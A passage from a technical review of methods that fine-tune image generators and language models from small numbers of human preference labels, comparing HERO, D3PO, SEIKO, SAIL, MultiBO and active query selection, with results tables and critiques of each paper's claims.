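where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. For a 512 × 512 image, the new noise lies about 40 from the liked noise, while two unrelated noises lie about 181 apart.

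The sampler adds more randomness during denoising, so the initial noise doesn't fully determine the image. Hiranaka and colleagues prove that the finished latent still depends on the initial noise, but the proof doesn't show how strongly. They also prove that the new noise has about the same length as ordinary noise if the added variance is small. That proof covers one round that starts from ordinary noise. If HERO applied the formula for eight rounds without rescaling, the noise would end up about 30% longer than the noise the generator normally receives.

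In a test that generated images of a black cat in a cardboard box, the success rate improved much more for the same number of labels when new images started from the noise behind images the person liked than when they started from fresh noise in every round. Starting every image near the best image's noise gave a success rate of 70.8%, but the results varied widely early in training, and Hiranaka and colleagues warn that the generator may settle on a mediocre image. Splitting the starting points evenly between the best image's noise and the noise of other good images worked best.

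The choice of starting noise may largely explain how HERO fixes the layout. HERO trains only on the last denoising steps. In the tests with Latent Reward Models, doing so made Stable Diffusion 1.5 worse at producing the right objects, yet HERO gets the number of roses right more often. Training on late steps can also affect early ones because all steps share the same weights, but starting from noise that has already led to a single rose is a more direct way to get another image with one rose.

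### What 512 labels achieved

The table shows the share of successful images on four tasks. DreamBooth fine-tunes the generator on a few example images, here the four that the rater liked best in the first batch.

| Method | One blue rose in a vase | Black cat in a box | Narcissus and its reflection | Mountains from a train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 35.4% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
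| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | 47.9% | 36.5% | 27.6% | 93.8% |
| DreamBooth | 47.9% | 45.3% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| Policy gradient on PickScore | 71.0% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 37.5% |
| HERO, 512 labels | 80.7% | 75.0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

HERO did best on every task, but its advantage over simpler methods was large only for the rose and the cat. A better prompt nearly solves the train window task without any labels. For the narcissus, Hiranaka and colleagues tried eight combinations of prompts with DreamBooth, and six of them gave 91–96%, as good as HERO. The labels seem most useful when the goal is hard to convey with either a prompt or a few examples.

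The HERO percentages reflect both the tuned generator and its saved noises, because the raters graded images from the final round, which started near noises they had liked. Running the untuned generator from the same noises would show how much the fine-tuning contributes.

Three raters each trained their own version for every task and then graded all the methods in the table except PickScore. This makes sense for a personal goal, since nobody else knows exactly what the person wanted, but it doesn't show whether other people would agree. Across the three raters, HERO's results had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points for the rose and 13 for the cat. Random variation among 64 test images accounts for only about 5 points of this.

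All the tests of HERO used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and almost all of them used a single prompt for both training and testing. Newer generators may already succeed at these tasks, which would leave less room for the labels to help. HERO also needs some good images at the start. If 1% of images are good, more than half of all batches of 64 will contain no good images.

### Which parts of HERO matter

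Hiranaka and colleagues tested variants of HERO on the narcissus task, using 512 labels for training and 200 images for evaluation.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 40% |
| 1 for good images, 0 for bad ones | 78% |
| Similarity to the average good latent, no learned embedding | 76% |
| Similarity to the average good image in the learned embedding | 82% |
| Similarity to the best image in the learned embedding (full HERO) | 91% |

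The rater's labels alone provide 38 of the 51 points HERO gains over the untuned generator. The embedding and the best image add the other 13.

Comparing 76% with 91% overstates the effect of the embedding, because the anchor also changes from the average good image to the best one. With the same anchor, the learned embedding raises success from 76% to 82%, which could be chance with 200 images. Changing the anchor while keeping the learned embedding adds another 9 points. That gain is less likely to be chance, but more training runs could still give a different gap.

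Relying on a single best image has drawbacks too. If the rater picks the wrong image, every reward in the batch changes, whereas a wrong good/bad label affects rewards only through how the embedding is trained. Rewarding similarity to one image can also reinforce its accidental features, such as the background or the shape of the vase. The tuned generator's images were slightly less diverse within a batch than the untuned generator's, as measured by the average similarity of their CLIP embeddings.

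### Does the training carry over to other prompts?

Two raters, one who preferred green scenery and one who preferred snow, trained separate generators on the train-window prompt. When the prompt changed to a hiker looking at mountains from a hilltop, each generator's images still matched its rater's preference. Hiranaka and colleagues show this with sample images but don't report a success rate.

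In a second test, the researchers trained the generator to avoid nudity on the single prompt "sexy", then tested it on 14 other suggestive prompts. The share of safe images rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. Both tests reused the saved noises as well as the tuned generator, so some of the effect may come from the noises.

### Is HERO's embedding a reward model?

HERO fits a network to human judgements and uses its scores to train the generator, so the network is a reward model in the ordinary sense, and also a preference model. Hiranaka and colleagues write that HERO "bypasses reward model training", but it bypasses only the training of a general reward model on a large dataset, which they say typically takes more than 100,000 examples.

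HERO trains the network on a batch of images that the rater has labelled, then uses it to score those same images. Unlike most preference models, the network never has to predict a judgement, because it turns the rater's existing labels into finer scores.

HERO's embedding and extra layers have about 28 million weights, and the rater supplies 64 labels per round. A network this large could memorise the labels and still fail on new images. In HERO, memorising them would still give a usable reward, roughly high for good images and low for bad ones, which helps explain how it can use such a large network.

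The drawback is that HERO needs a label for every image it trains on, while an ordinary preference model could score thousands of unlabeled images between batches. HERO's success is therefore not evidence that a network trained on 512 labels can score images the rater hasn't seen.

### D3PO: training on the choices themselves

If the reward model only scores images that already have labels, one could leave it out. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) does this with D3PO, which adapts DPO to diffusion models.

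Standard DPO would have to compare the probabilities of two complete denoising chains, which would take more than 100 GB of GPU memory. D3PO instead treats every step as a separate choice. For each step it computes

h = log(p_new(z_{t−1} | z_t) / p_ref(z_{t−1} | z_t))

where p_new is the generator in training and p_ref is a reference copy. As in ordinary DPO, β · h serves as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss, and β controls how strongly training holds the generator to the reference.

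A person judges only the finished images, so D3PO treats every step towards the preferred image as better than the corresponding step towards the rejected one. With 20 denoising steps, one choice becomes 20 training examples. Some of these will be wrong, because a person can reject an image for a fault that arose in a single step.

Yang and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to learning the best possible reward model and then training on it. Their derivation leaves out a normalising constant that depends on the current latent. The constant cancels at the first step, where both images start from the same noise, but not at later steps, where their latents differ. The equivalence is therefore only approximate over the whole chain.

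To improve how the generator drew hands, raters checked 1,000 images in each of five rounds and marked those with deformed hands. D3PO's training counted every unmarked image as preferred to the marked ones made from the same starting noise. After each round, the tuned generator became the new reference. The limit on how far the generator could move from its reference therefore applied to each round separately, and the generator could keep moving away from the original.

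D3PO produced normal hands in 33.3% of images after about 5,000 labels. HERO started at 11.9% and reached 34.2% with 1,152 labels. As a cautious estimate, Hiranaka and colleagues count each choice of a best image as 20 ordinary labels, which raises HERO's total to 1,332, about a quarter of D3PO's. But they took D3PO's result from its own paper, so different people judged the two sets of hands. The success rates are close enough that differences in the judges' strictness could matter, though probably not enough to cancel a fourfold difference in labels.

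D3PO has better evidence from independent raters. In a test of how well images match their prompts, 16 people compared pairs of images for 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. That is about 40,000 comparisons, far more than one person could supply for a narrow goal. Five other people then judged images from four versions of the generator for 300 prompts. They preferred D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the untuned generator and 18.7% for the better of the other two methods.

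According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), training without a reward model avoids the risk of using a badly specified one, but a reward model can score new prompts and be reused in several rounds of fine-tuning. HERO trains a reward model but gets little of this benefit, because the model scores only labelled images.

### Scoring more images between rounds of questions

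A surrogate that scores unlabelled images can make more use of each label, but the generator may then move away from the images on which the surrogate was trained. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, designed a loop called SEIKO to limit this. In each round, the system queries the true reward for new samples, refits a surrogate to all the data so far, and updates the generator without further queries. The update maximises

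predicted reward + uncertainty bonus − α · KL(from the original) − β · KL(from the previous round)

The penalty relative to the original generator discourages unnatural outputs. The penalty relative to the previous round keeps the new generator close to the one whose outputs the person has just labelled, where the surrogate should be most accurate. The bonus favours outputs about which the surrogate is uncertain, so that the next queries cover new kinds of output.

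*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of loop but updates the generator with a different method, called SQDF. The surrogate is a small network on top of frozen CLIP embeddings. It learns from a total of 15,360 queries, with 1,024 in the first round, then 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. The answers come from an automatic aesthetic scorer made by the organisation LAION, not from a person.

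Between queries, SQDF updates the generator 20 times, using 64 images per update. For each image, it takes one denoising step, predicts the finished image with a separate fast network, and scores the prediction with the surrogate. It then updates the generator with the gradient of this score, which passes through only one of the generator's denoising steps. This avoids the high memory use and vanishing gradients of backpropagating through every step.

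The surrogate scores 1,280 images per round, and the aesthetic scorer scores more than that in every round after the first. The surrogate's main contribution is therefore the gradient, which a person's verdict can't provide.

With the same 15,360 queries, policy-gradient training directly on the aesthetic scores reached an average of 6.63, while SEIKO reached 7.80 and SQDF 7.87. SEIKO and SQDF differed more in ImageReward, which neither method was trained to raise. SEIKO's images scored −1.69 and SQDF's 1.14. SEIKO's higher aesthetic score came with a worse match to the prompt, which SQDF largely avoided.

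Replacing the aesthetic scorer with a person would make the task harder. At half a second each, 15,360 judgements would take more than two hours, and the person would give noisy good/bad labels instead of consistent numerical scores. The LAION scorer is also a small network on CLIP embeddings, the same form as the surrogate trained to imitate it, and a person's judgement is unlikely to have that form.

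SQDF also gives little weight to early denoising steps. Its discount factor is 0.9 per step, so the first of 50 steps counts for less than 1% as much as the last. Kang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that early steps have limited influence and that predictions at those steps are poor. This seems reasonable for general aesthetics, but it would probably work less well for the blue rose, because the early steps determine how many roses appear.

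### Letting the generator judge its own images

*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgments only in its first step, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO on 50,000 human choices, about 6% of the Pick-a-Pic dataset. In each later round, the generator makes eight images for each of 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts and ranks them itself. The highest- and lowest-ranked images for each prompt become a new training pair.

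The ranking uses the reward that DPO defines implicitly. SAIL adds noise ε to an image and asks both the tuned generator and an earlier reference version to predict it. The score is

r(x) ≈ −(β/2) · (‖ε − ε̂_tuned‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_ref‖²)

averaged over ten random draws of the noise and noise level. An image scores high if tuning has made the generator better at predicting the noise added to it, which indicates that the tuned generator considers the image more probable than the reference did.

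The average ImageReward score rose from −0.01 for the untuned generator to 0.07 after training on the human choices, then to 0.11, 0.17 and 0.23 over three rounds of self-ranking. Ordinary DPO trained on the full dataset of about 850,000 choices reached 0.21. On PickScore, SAIL ended slightly below ordinary DPO, at 21.00 compared with 21.07.

The self-ranked pairs contain no new information from people, so the gains must come from using the original choices more fully. This may happen because each round uses the latest generator as its reference, which lets training go further in the direction set by the human choices. If the generator learned something wrong from those choices, self-ranking would reinforce it.

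Mixing some of the original human choices into every round helps limit this. Without them, the second round reached an ImageReward score of 0.156 instead of 0.173, and PickScore fell below its first-round level. According to He and colleagues, images made from different noises also became more alike, while the reward scores the generator assigned to its own images rose artificially and so did not indicate progress.

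Automatic scorers graded all these results. The 50,000 starting choices are also about 100 times as many as HERO's raters gave for each task. With only a few hundred labels, the generator's first ranking would probably be much less accurate, and every later round would build on its mistakes.

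## Which outputs should the person be asked to judge next?

When a person can give only a few hundred labels, the choice of outputs to label matters. HERO and D3PO show the rater whatever the generator has just made, although HERO starts new images from noise close to the noise that produced images the rater liked. A system can also make more candidates than the person has time to judge and show only those whose labels would be most useful.

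### What a random question wastes

Comparing random pairs of outputs becomes less useful as the generator improves. Suppose a rater compares random pairs of blue-rose images from a generator that succeeds 35% of the time. The chance that a pair contains one success and one failure is 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 46%. In the other pairs, both images succeed or both fail, so the rater's choice reveals little about what separates a success from a failure. Once training raises the success rate to 95%, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one of each.

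In one example, Asghari and colleagues sampled 16 language model answers to a prompt asking whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. A rater's choice between two of them, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", reveals at most a taste in phrasing, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." shows which answer the rater thinks is correct.

### Ignorance and noise

A preference model may predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer one image over another either because it has been trained on too few labels (epistemic uncertainty) or because it has been trained on plenty and people are split (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. When 72% of people preferred one of the two cat-girl images, a thousand more votes would have estimated that share precisely, but the next person's choice would have been about as hard to predict as before.

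An ensemble can help to tell the two apart. Take 100 preference models trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. For one pair of images, which we can call the agreed pair, every model predicts a 50% chance that the rater will choose the left image. For another, the disputed pair, half the models predict 10% and half predict 90%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but the variance differs:

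variance for the agreed pair = 0

variance for the disputed pair = (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16

We can treat each model as a hypothesis and, after the rater answers, multiply its weight by the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks the left image of the disputed pair, the models that gave that choice a 90% probability go from half of the total weight to nine tenths. On the agreed pair, every model gave the choice the same probability, so the weights don't change. An answer on the disputed pair therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about which models are right, compared with none for the agreed pair.

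Noise makes even a good question less valuable. If 20% of labels flip at random, the two groups should predict 26% and 74% chances that the left image is recorded as the winner. The variance of these predictions falls from 0.16 to 0.058. It is multiplied by (1 − 2e)², the same factor that determined how many noisy labels replace one clean label.

The method fails if the models make the same errors, which can happen when they are trained in the same way on the same labels. The variance is then low even though all their predictions are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues asked people about the clips on which their ensemble disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it made learning worse on some tasks.

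### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

A person with one picture in mind needs to find the highest-scoring image by answering few questions, which doesn't require a model that scores every image correctly. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or effort. Preferential Bayesian optimisation works from choices between options and has three parts.

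The first part is a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of a latent code from the labelled codes near it and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. A common measure of similarity between two codes is

k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between them and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades. If the scores f of the labelled codes were known, the prediction for a new code would be

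mean = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ f

variance = 1 − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

where K holds the similarities among the labelled codes and k* those between the new code and each labelled one. Suppose there is one labelled code and its score is 1. At a distance of 0.3ℓ, the predicted score is 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.29. At a distance of ℓ it is 0.61 ± 0.80, and at 3ℓ it is 0.01 ± 1.00. Far from any label, the prediction returns to the average and the uncertainty to its maximum, so a Gaussian process measures ignorance without an ensemble.

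The rater gives choices instead of scores, so the method also needs a likelihood, a formula for how probable each choice is given the scores. Either the Bradley-Terry or the Thurstone model works. The method then fits scores that make the recorded choices probable while still varying smoothly from one code to the next.

Finally, a rule picks the next question. A popular one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

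EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f_best, 0)]

If the best score so far is 1.0, a candidate predicted at 1.0 ± 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.04. A candidate predicted at 0.8 ± 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.12, so the rule chooses it despite its lower predicted score. The rule favours uncertain candidates, but only if they have a fair chance of being the best.

In 2005, Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani combined the Gaussian process with a likelihood for choices. Nakashima, Yang and Baba (2024), in *SwipeGANSpace*, credit Eric Brochu and colleagues with turning this into an interactive search in 2007. Early uses included choosing the look of a material or an animation, where a person adjusts perhaps ten parameters.

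### Why the search needs a subspace

A search that works for ten parameters fails on an image generator's latent code, which has hundreds or thousands of numbers. Trying every combination of a high and a low value takes 16 trials for four numbers and 65,536 for sixteen, but a patient rater answers about 50 questions.

The Gaussian process also fails in high dimensions, because random codes, like a diffusion model's initial noise, are almost all equally far apart. For codes of 512 numbers, the distance is about 32. A labelled code's similarity to almost every other code is 0.006 with a length scale of 10, which makes its label nearly useless elsewhere, and about 0.6 with a length scale of 32. The rule cannot distinguish between unlabelled codes in either case.

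*Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search* (Chong, Shen and colleagues, 2019) lets the person search a small region directly. The interface shows four images, and four sliders blend their latent codes into a new image. The system records the person's final blend as preferred to the four original images. It keeps the blend as one of the next four images and picks the other three by expected improvement. In each round, the person therefore picks the best point in a three-dimensional region and sees many more images than the system records.

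Richer answers take longer to give. Three participants spent an average of 53.4 seconds per round with four sliders and 17.2 seconds with one. In another small test, Chong and colleagues compared four rounds of four sliders with 15 rounds of one slider. At those speeds, the four-slider session would take about 214 seconds and the one-slider session about 258, so using four sliders would reduce the number of rounds by 73% but the time by only about 17%.

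Nakashima and colleagues' program shows a person one face at a time, and the person swipes right if they prefer it to the previous face or left if they prefer the previous one. The faces come from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network for images, trained here on faces. Because each swipe gives little information, the researchers searched only the 4, 8 or 16 directions that account for most of the variation in StyleGAN's 512-number codes.

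They also varied only one direction per question, choosing the direction i with the highest value of

U_i = r_i + √(0.5 · log t / N_i)

where r_i is how often the person has preferred the new face after a change in that direction, N_i is how often the program has tried it, and t is the number of questions so far. After 20 questions, a direction with a 50% success rate scores 0.89 if the program has tried it ten times and 1.37 if it has tried it twice. The rule therefore returns to neglected directions unless they have clearly failed.

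In simulations with ten target faces, varying one direction at a time made no clear difference with four directions but helped with eight or sixteen. Fourteen people then used the method to design avatars, such as a lawyer or a teacher, with at most 50 comparisons each. On a seven-point scale, their median efficiency rating with four directions was two points higher for the method than for the baselines.

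Participants said that as the search closed in on a face, the pairs looked almost identical and were hard to judge. They also took longer over these pairs than over random faces. A mathematically useful question can therefore get a noisy answer. Expected improvement doesn't account for this unless the likelihood allows more error on similar pairs. Participants also asked for a way to reject both faces.

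Some participants changed their minds while making their choices. One wanted male avatars, became interested in female ones after several appeared, and then went back to male ones. A standard Gaussian process assumes a fixed preference and would treat such changes as noise. Nakashima and colleagues propose giving recent choices more weight.

Using fewer directions makes the search faster, but the face the person wants may not be in the smaller subspace. With only four directions, the generator produced similar faces, and participants complained of seeing the same ones again.

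### MultiBO: choosing among four images

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to diffusion models. Its method, MultiBO, is for someone whose prompt already produces roughly the right image but who can't get closer with words. In each of 50 rounds, the person sees four images from SDXL and picks one or more that are closest to the target. MultiBO trains no network, and the prompt and initial noise stay the same throughout.

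MultiBO changes the generator's self-attention, the part of the network in which each position in the image draws on the others through queries, keys and values. It warps these internal feature maps by shifting, scaling, rotating and shearing them, then bending them by moving nine grid points. About two dozen numbers describe such a warp, compared with about 16,000 for the latent. MultiBO applies the warp only during the first 20% of the denoising steps, while the layout is forming, and only in the middle and later attention layers. Warping the earliest layers as well destroyed the resemblance to the starting image, and warping only the last few layers had very little effect.

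If the person picks one image w out of K, the likelihood is

P(w) = exp(f_w) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

which is Bradley-Terry extended to more than two options. For a selection A of several images, Rajagopalan and colleagues use

P(A) = exp(Σ_{j in A} f_j) / (Π_j (1 + exp(f_j)) − 1)

Contrary to what they write, the selection formula doesn't reduce to the single-choice formula when A contains one image. With four equal scores of zero, the single-choice formula gives each image a probability of 1/4, while the selection formula gives each single pick 1/15, because it also allows for the 11 larger selections. The selection formula also depends on the scores themselves, not just their differences. Raising all four scores by the same amount makes larger selections more probable, so the number of images a person picks is evidence of how good the whole set is.

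MultiBO finds the single warp with the highest expected improvement and places four points on the line between it and the best warp so far, because finding the four most useful images jointly would take too much computation. It then shifts each point randomly, mostly in the directions that change the predicted score the most. The four images should therefore range from close to the current best to more exploratory, without being near-copies of each other.

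### How close MultiBO came

In the tests, a person chose a target image and a similar starting image, then steered from the starting image towards the target. Thirty outside evaluators picked the two methods whose final images came closest to the target. The table also gives two automatic measures. Images closer to the target have a higher CLIP similarity and a lower LPIPS, which is a distance based on a network's visual features. DEMON, DNO and DAS steer a frozen generator during sampling, and IterComp fine-tunes it.

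| Method | Source of feedback | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBO | Person | 0.936 | 0.550 | 70.8% |
| MultiBO | LPIPS distance to the target | 0.911 | 0.592 | 31.8% |
| DEMON | Person | not reported | not reported | 15.6% |
| MultiBO | Aesthetic score | 0.884 | 0.642 | 11.3% |
| DEMON | Aesthetic score | 0.811 | 0.679 | 9.6% |
| IterComp | Preference dataset | 0.854 | 0.699 | 6.5% |
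| DNO | PickScore | 0.883 | 0.645 | 5.4% |
| DAS | PickScore | 0.876 | 0.663 | 0.5% |

The paper doesn't define its win rates, and they can't be shares of first-place rankings because they add up to 151%. The ranking is still clear, and the evaluators agreed fairly well (Kendall's W was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings).

Most of the baselines had no information about the target, so they had little chance of winning. The fairest comparison is with DEMON steered by a person's choices, which had the same kind of feedback and did much worse. DEMON searches the noise directly, in thousands of dimensions, and stopped improving after about 30 rounds. MultiBO also did worse, with a CLIP similarity of 0.80, when it searched a 100-dimensional subspace of the noisy latent instead of the warps. These results support using a small, well-chosen search space.

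The person came closer to the target than the LPIPS-guided search did, even as measured by LPIPS. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice nuances that automatic measures don't capture. This doesn't follow, because a search guided by LPIPS that ends with a worse LPIPS than the person's didn't search well. A better search might have beaten the person on that measure.

Showing four images worked much better than showing two, partly because the person saw twice as many images. With two images, CLIP similarity was only 0.81 after 50 rounds. Going from four images to six improved LPIPS only from 0.55 to 0.54, and showing ten worsened it to 0.64, which the researchers attribute to people choosing less reliably when they have too many options.

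The targets were existing images, so the tests don't show how well the method works for a picture that someone only imagines and that may change during the search. The paper also doesn't report how many people did the steering. It shows failures, which the researchers attribute partly to rounds in which all four images were equally good or bad, and partly to changes that no warp can make.

### Does MultiBO avoid reward hacking?

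Rajagopalan and colleagues claim that it does. Their main evidence is a comparison of methods that all optimised an automatic aesthetic score. They use ImageReward, which none of these runs optimised, as a check.

| Method | Feedback | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | Aesthetic score | 7.77 | −0.98 |
| DAS | Aesthetic score | 7.70 | −1.23 |
| DEMON | Aesthetic score | 7.27 | 0.49 |
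| MultiBO | Aesthetic score | 7.23 | 0.73 |
| MultiBO | Person | 6.67 | 0.89 |

DNO and DAS produced visibly poor images with very high aesthetic scores. MultiBO did not, but it also raised the score less. DEMON reached nearly the same score as MultiBO and also avoided most of the damage. These results suggest that a limited search damages images less, but they can't show what would happen if MultiBO pushed the score to 7.7, which its warps may not be able to do.

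Replacing the person with the aesthetic scorer raised the aesthetic score from 6.67 to 7.23 and cut the win rate from 71% to 11%. The drop in win rate does not establish reward hacking, because evaluators judged closeness to a target that the scorer was not given, and even an accurate aesthetic scorer would have had a low win rate.

The claim is more convincing when a person gives the feedback. The Gaussian process could overrate some strange warp, but the search would then tend to propose images near it, and the person could reject them in the next round. This protection depends on the person checking images in every round, so it would disappear if someone used the fitted Gaussian process to score thousands of images without those checks.

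### Choosing questions for a language model

Preferential Bayesian optimisation finds one good output for one person. Training a language model requires a reward model that works across many prompts, so the questions put to people should improve the reward model as a whole. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach with Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

Their reward model runs an answer through a copy of Gemma and turns the resulting embedding into a score with a small network called a head. They added 100 more heads to form an ensemble. All the heads use the same embedding, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

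Each of the 100 heads is the sum of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. Training fits the sums to the labels where they exist. Elsewhere, the heads' predictions still differ because their fixed networks differ. This reduces the risk that all 100 heads make the same mistake.

Each round uses 64 prompts and proceeds as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
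2. For every pair, the 100 heads predict the chance that the rater will prefer one answer to the other. The rater sees the pair with the largest variance in these predictions.
3. The choices update the main reward model, including its copy of Gemma, and then the learning part of each of the 100 heads.
4. The main reward model's scores update the language model, and the next round begins.

The water-intake pairs above have the lowest and highest variance among the 16 answers. Asghari and colleagues computed these variances before the heads had learned from any labels. At that stage, the variance mostly reflects how much the two embeddings differ, rather than anything the ensemble has learned about what the rater cares about. The example therefore shows that Gemma already represents "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as nearly the same answer.

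### The nudge that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues avoided this with a small change to the language model's update. For an answer y compared with y′, the strength of the update is

signal = P(y over y′) − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes y more probable and a negative one less probable. Without ε, a pair with P = 0.7 gives +0.2 for the better answer and −0.2 for the worse one. If ε is 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. Asghari and colleagues call ε an affirmative nudge.

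They show that it works but don't explain why. A plausible reason is that making an answer less probable doesn't determine which answers become more probable instead, and some of those may be nonsense. The nudge shifts training towards reinforcing answers that the model wrote. Lowering the learning rate also delayed the collapse but gave worse results. A separate penalty keeps the language model close to a running average of its own recent weights.

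Updating the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model, did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the full method.

### Tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected

Asghari and colleagues measured the tenfold saving in labels, from 200,000 offline to under 20,000 online, by comparing how often each trained model's answers beat the original Gemma's on 1,000 new prompts. They write that earlier work on choosing questions reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

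Only part of the tenfold gain comes from choosing the questions, because online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training. The offline version also lacked the nudge.

The headline figure of a thousandfold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. They then extended both curves and found that a million choices with their method should match a billion choices offline. A billion is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the offline experiment.

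Such a long extrapolation is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for their method as for offline training. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million choices would be about 230. The projection also depends on both methods approaching a 100% win rate as labels accumulate, although either might level off sooner.

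A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, made all the choices in place of people and also judged the final win rates. It had been trained on real human feedback, but it chose at random with exactly the probabilities given by Bradley-Terry, the formula the smaller reward model assumes. Its choices were therefore free of fatigue and shifting standards, and they were no less consistent on similar answers than the formula predicts. The experiment is good evidence that well-chosen questions help under these conditions. It is weaker evidence that they help a person with a narrow goal, since even 20,000 choices is about 40 times as many labels as HERO's raters gave.

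### Optimism: asking about outputs that might be excellent

Choosing the pair with the most variance gives uncertainty about bad outputs the same weight as uncertainty about good ones. If the aim is to find good outputs, it makes sense to ask about those that might be excellent. SEIKO, the loop designed by Uehara and colleagues, does this by adding an uncertainty bonus to each output's predicted score. An output predicted at 0.5 ± 0.3 gets an optimistic score of 0.8 and beats one predicted at 0.6 ± 0.05, which gets 0.65. An output predicted at 0.1 ± 0.3 gets only 0.4, so SEIKO rarely selects it even though it is just as uncertain as the first.

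SEIKO has two ways to compute the bonus. One compares an output's features, taken from the surrogate's last layer, with those of the labelled outputs:

bonus(x) = C · min(1, √(φ(x)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ φ(x)))

where φ(x) is the list of features, Σ sums up the features of all labelled outputs, and C and λ are constants. With λ = 1 and features of length one, an output with entirely new features gets a bonus of C, and one whose features match 99 labelled outputs gets a tenth of that.

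The other version of SEIKO trains several surrogates on random resamples of the labels and uses the highest of their scores, so an output is worth trying if any one surrogate scores it highly. Yoon and colleagues used their ensemble in the opposite way, rejecting an image if any member gave it a low score.

Unlike the other methods here, SEIKO doesn't pick questions from a list of candidates. It trains the generator on the optimistic scores, and the next questions are simply what the generator then produces. If this training worked perfectly, the generator's distribution after round i would be

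p_i(x) ∝ exp((predicted reward + bonus) / (α + β)) · p_{i−1}(x)^(β/(α+β)) · p_0(x)^(α/(α+β))

where p_0 is the original generator and α and β are the weights of the two KL penalties. An output that the original could never produce keeps a probability of zero, so optimism can't send the search into images that are pure noise.

### What the theory guarantees

Uehara and colleagues prove a bound on SEIKO's regret, which is how far its generators fall short of any other generator, averaged over the rounds. Each generator's score is its true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original generator. The main assumption is that the surrogate's error on any output never exceeds the bonus.

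The argument starts from the fact that, under this assumption, the optimistic score is never below the true reward. A rival's true reward is therefore no higher than its optimistic score. SEIKO trains its generator to maximise the optimistic score, so over the rounds no rival can do better by that measure. And the optimistic score of SEIKO's own outputs exceeds their true reward by at most twice the bonus. Putting these together gives

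average regret ≤ 2 × the average bonus on SEIKO's own outputs

So if SEIKO's outputs fall well short of a rival's in some rounds, those outputs must have large bonuses. Labeling them shrinks the bonuses, so the shortfall can't last long.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of d features, the bound shrinks roughly as d/√K after K labels. With 50 features, d/√K falls below 1, the full range of the reward, only after 2,500 labels. The theorem gives a reason to use optimism, but its bound is too loose to be useful for the first few hundred labels. The theorem also assumes numerical ratings with random errors. According to Asghari and colleagues' review, theorists treat learning from choices as a "dueling bandit" problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one wins. Several methods for language models also add exploration bonuses when learning from choices.

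### What SEIKO achieved, and what happened when others ran it

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on images, using the LAION aesthetic scorer in place of a rater. They also tested it on fluorescent proteins, using 2,000 queries to a model trained on measured fluorescence.

| Method | Images | Proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from a surrogate trained once | 5.78 | 3.62 |
| Policy gradient on the true scores | 6.13 | 3.63 |
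| Repeated rounds, no bonus and no penalty for leaving the previous round | 6.24 | 3.62 |
| Fine-tuning on a surrogate trained once | 7.22 | 3.66 |
| SEIKO, resampled surrogates | 7.77 | 3.87 |
| SEIKO, feature-based bonus | 8.17 | 3.84 |

On images, repeated rounds without the bonus or the penalty did worse than collecting all the labels at the start. SEIKO adds both, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bonus contributes by itself.

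The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) credits SEIKO's efficiency to optimism and to updating the generator using only the surrogate, not the true scores. Later work has used SEIKO mainly as a starting point or a baseline. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) adopts the feature-based bonus on the grounds that it usually gives higher aesthetic scores. It sets the budget at 19,200 scorer calls, but the rounds in the original image experiment add up to 15,360, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

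Kang and colleagues ran both versions and found the reverse order. The resampled surrogates reached 7.80 and the feature-based bonus reached 7.49, so it is still unclear which bonus works better.

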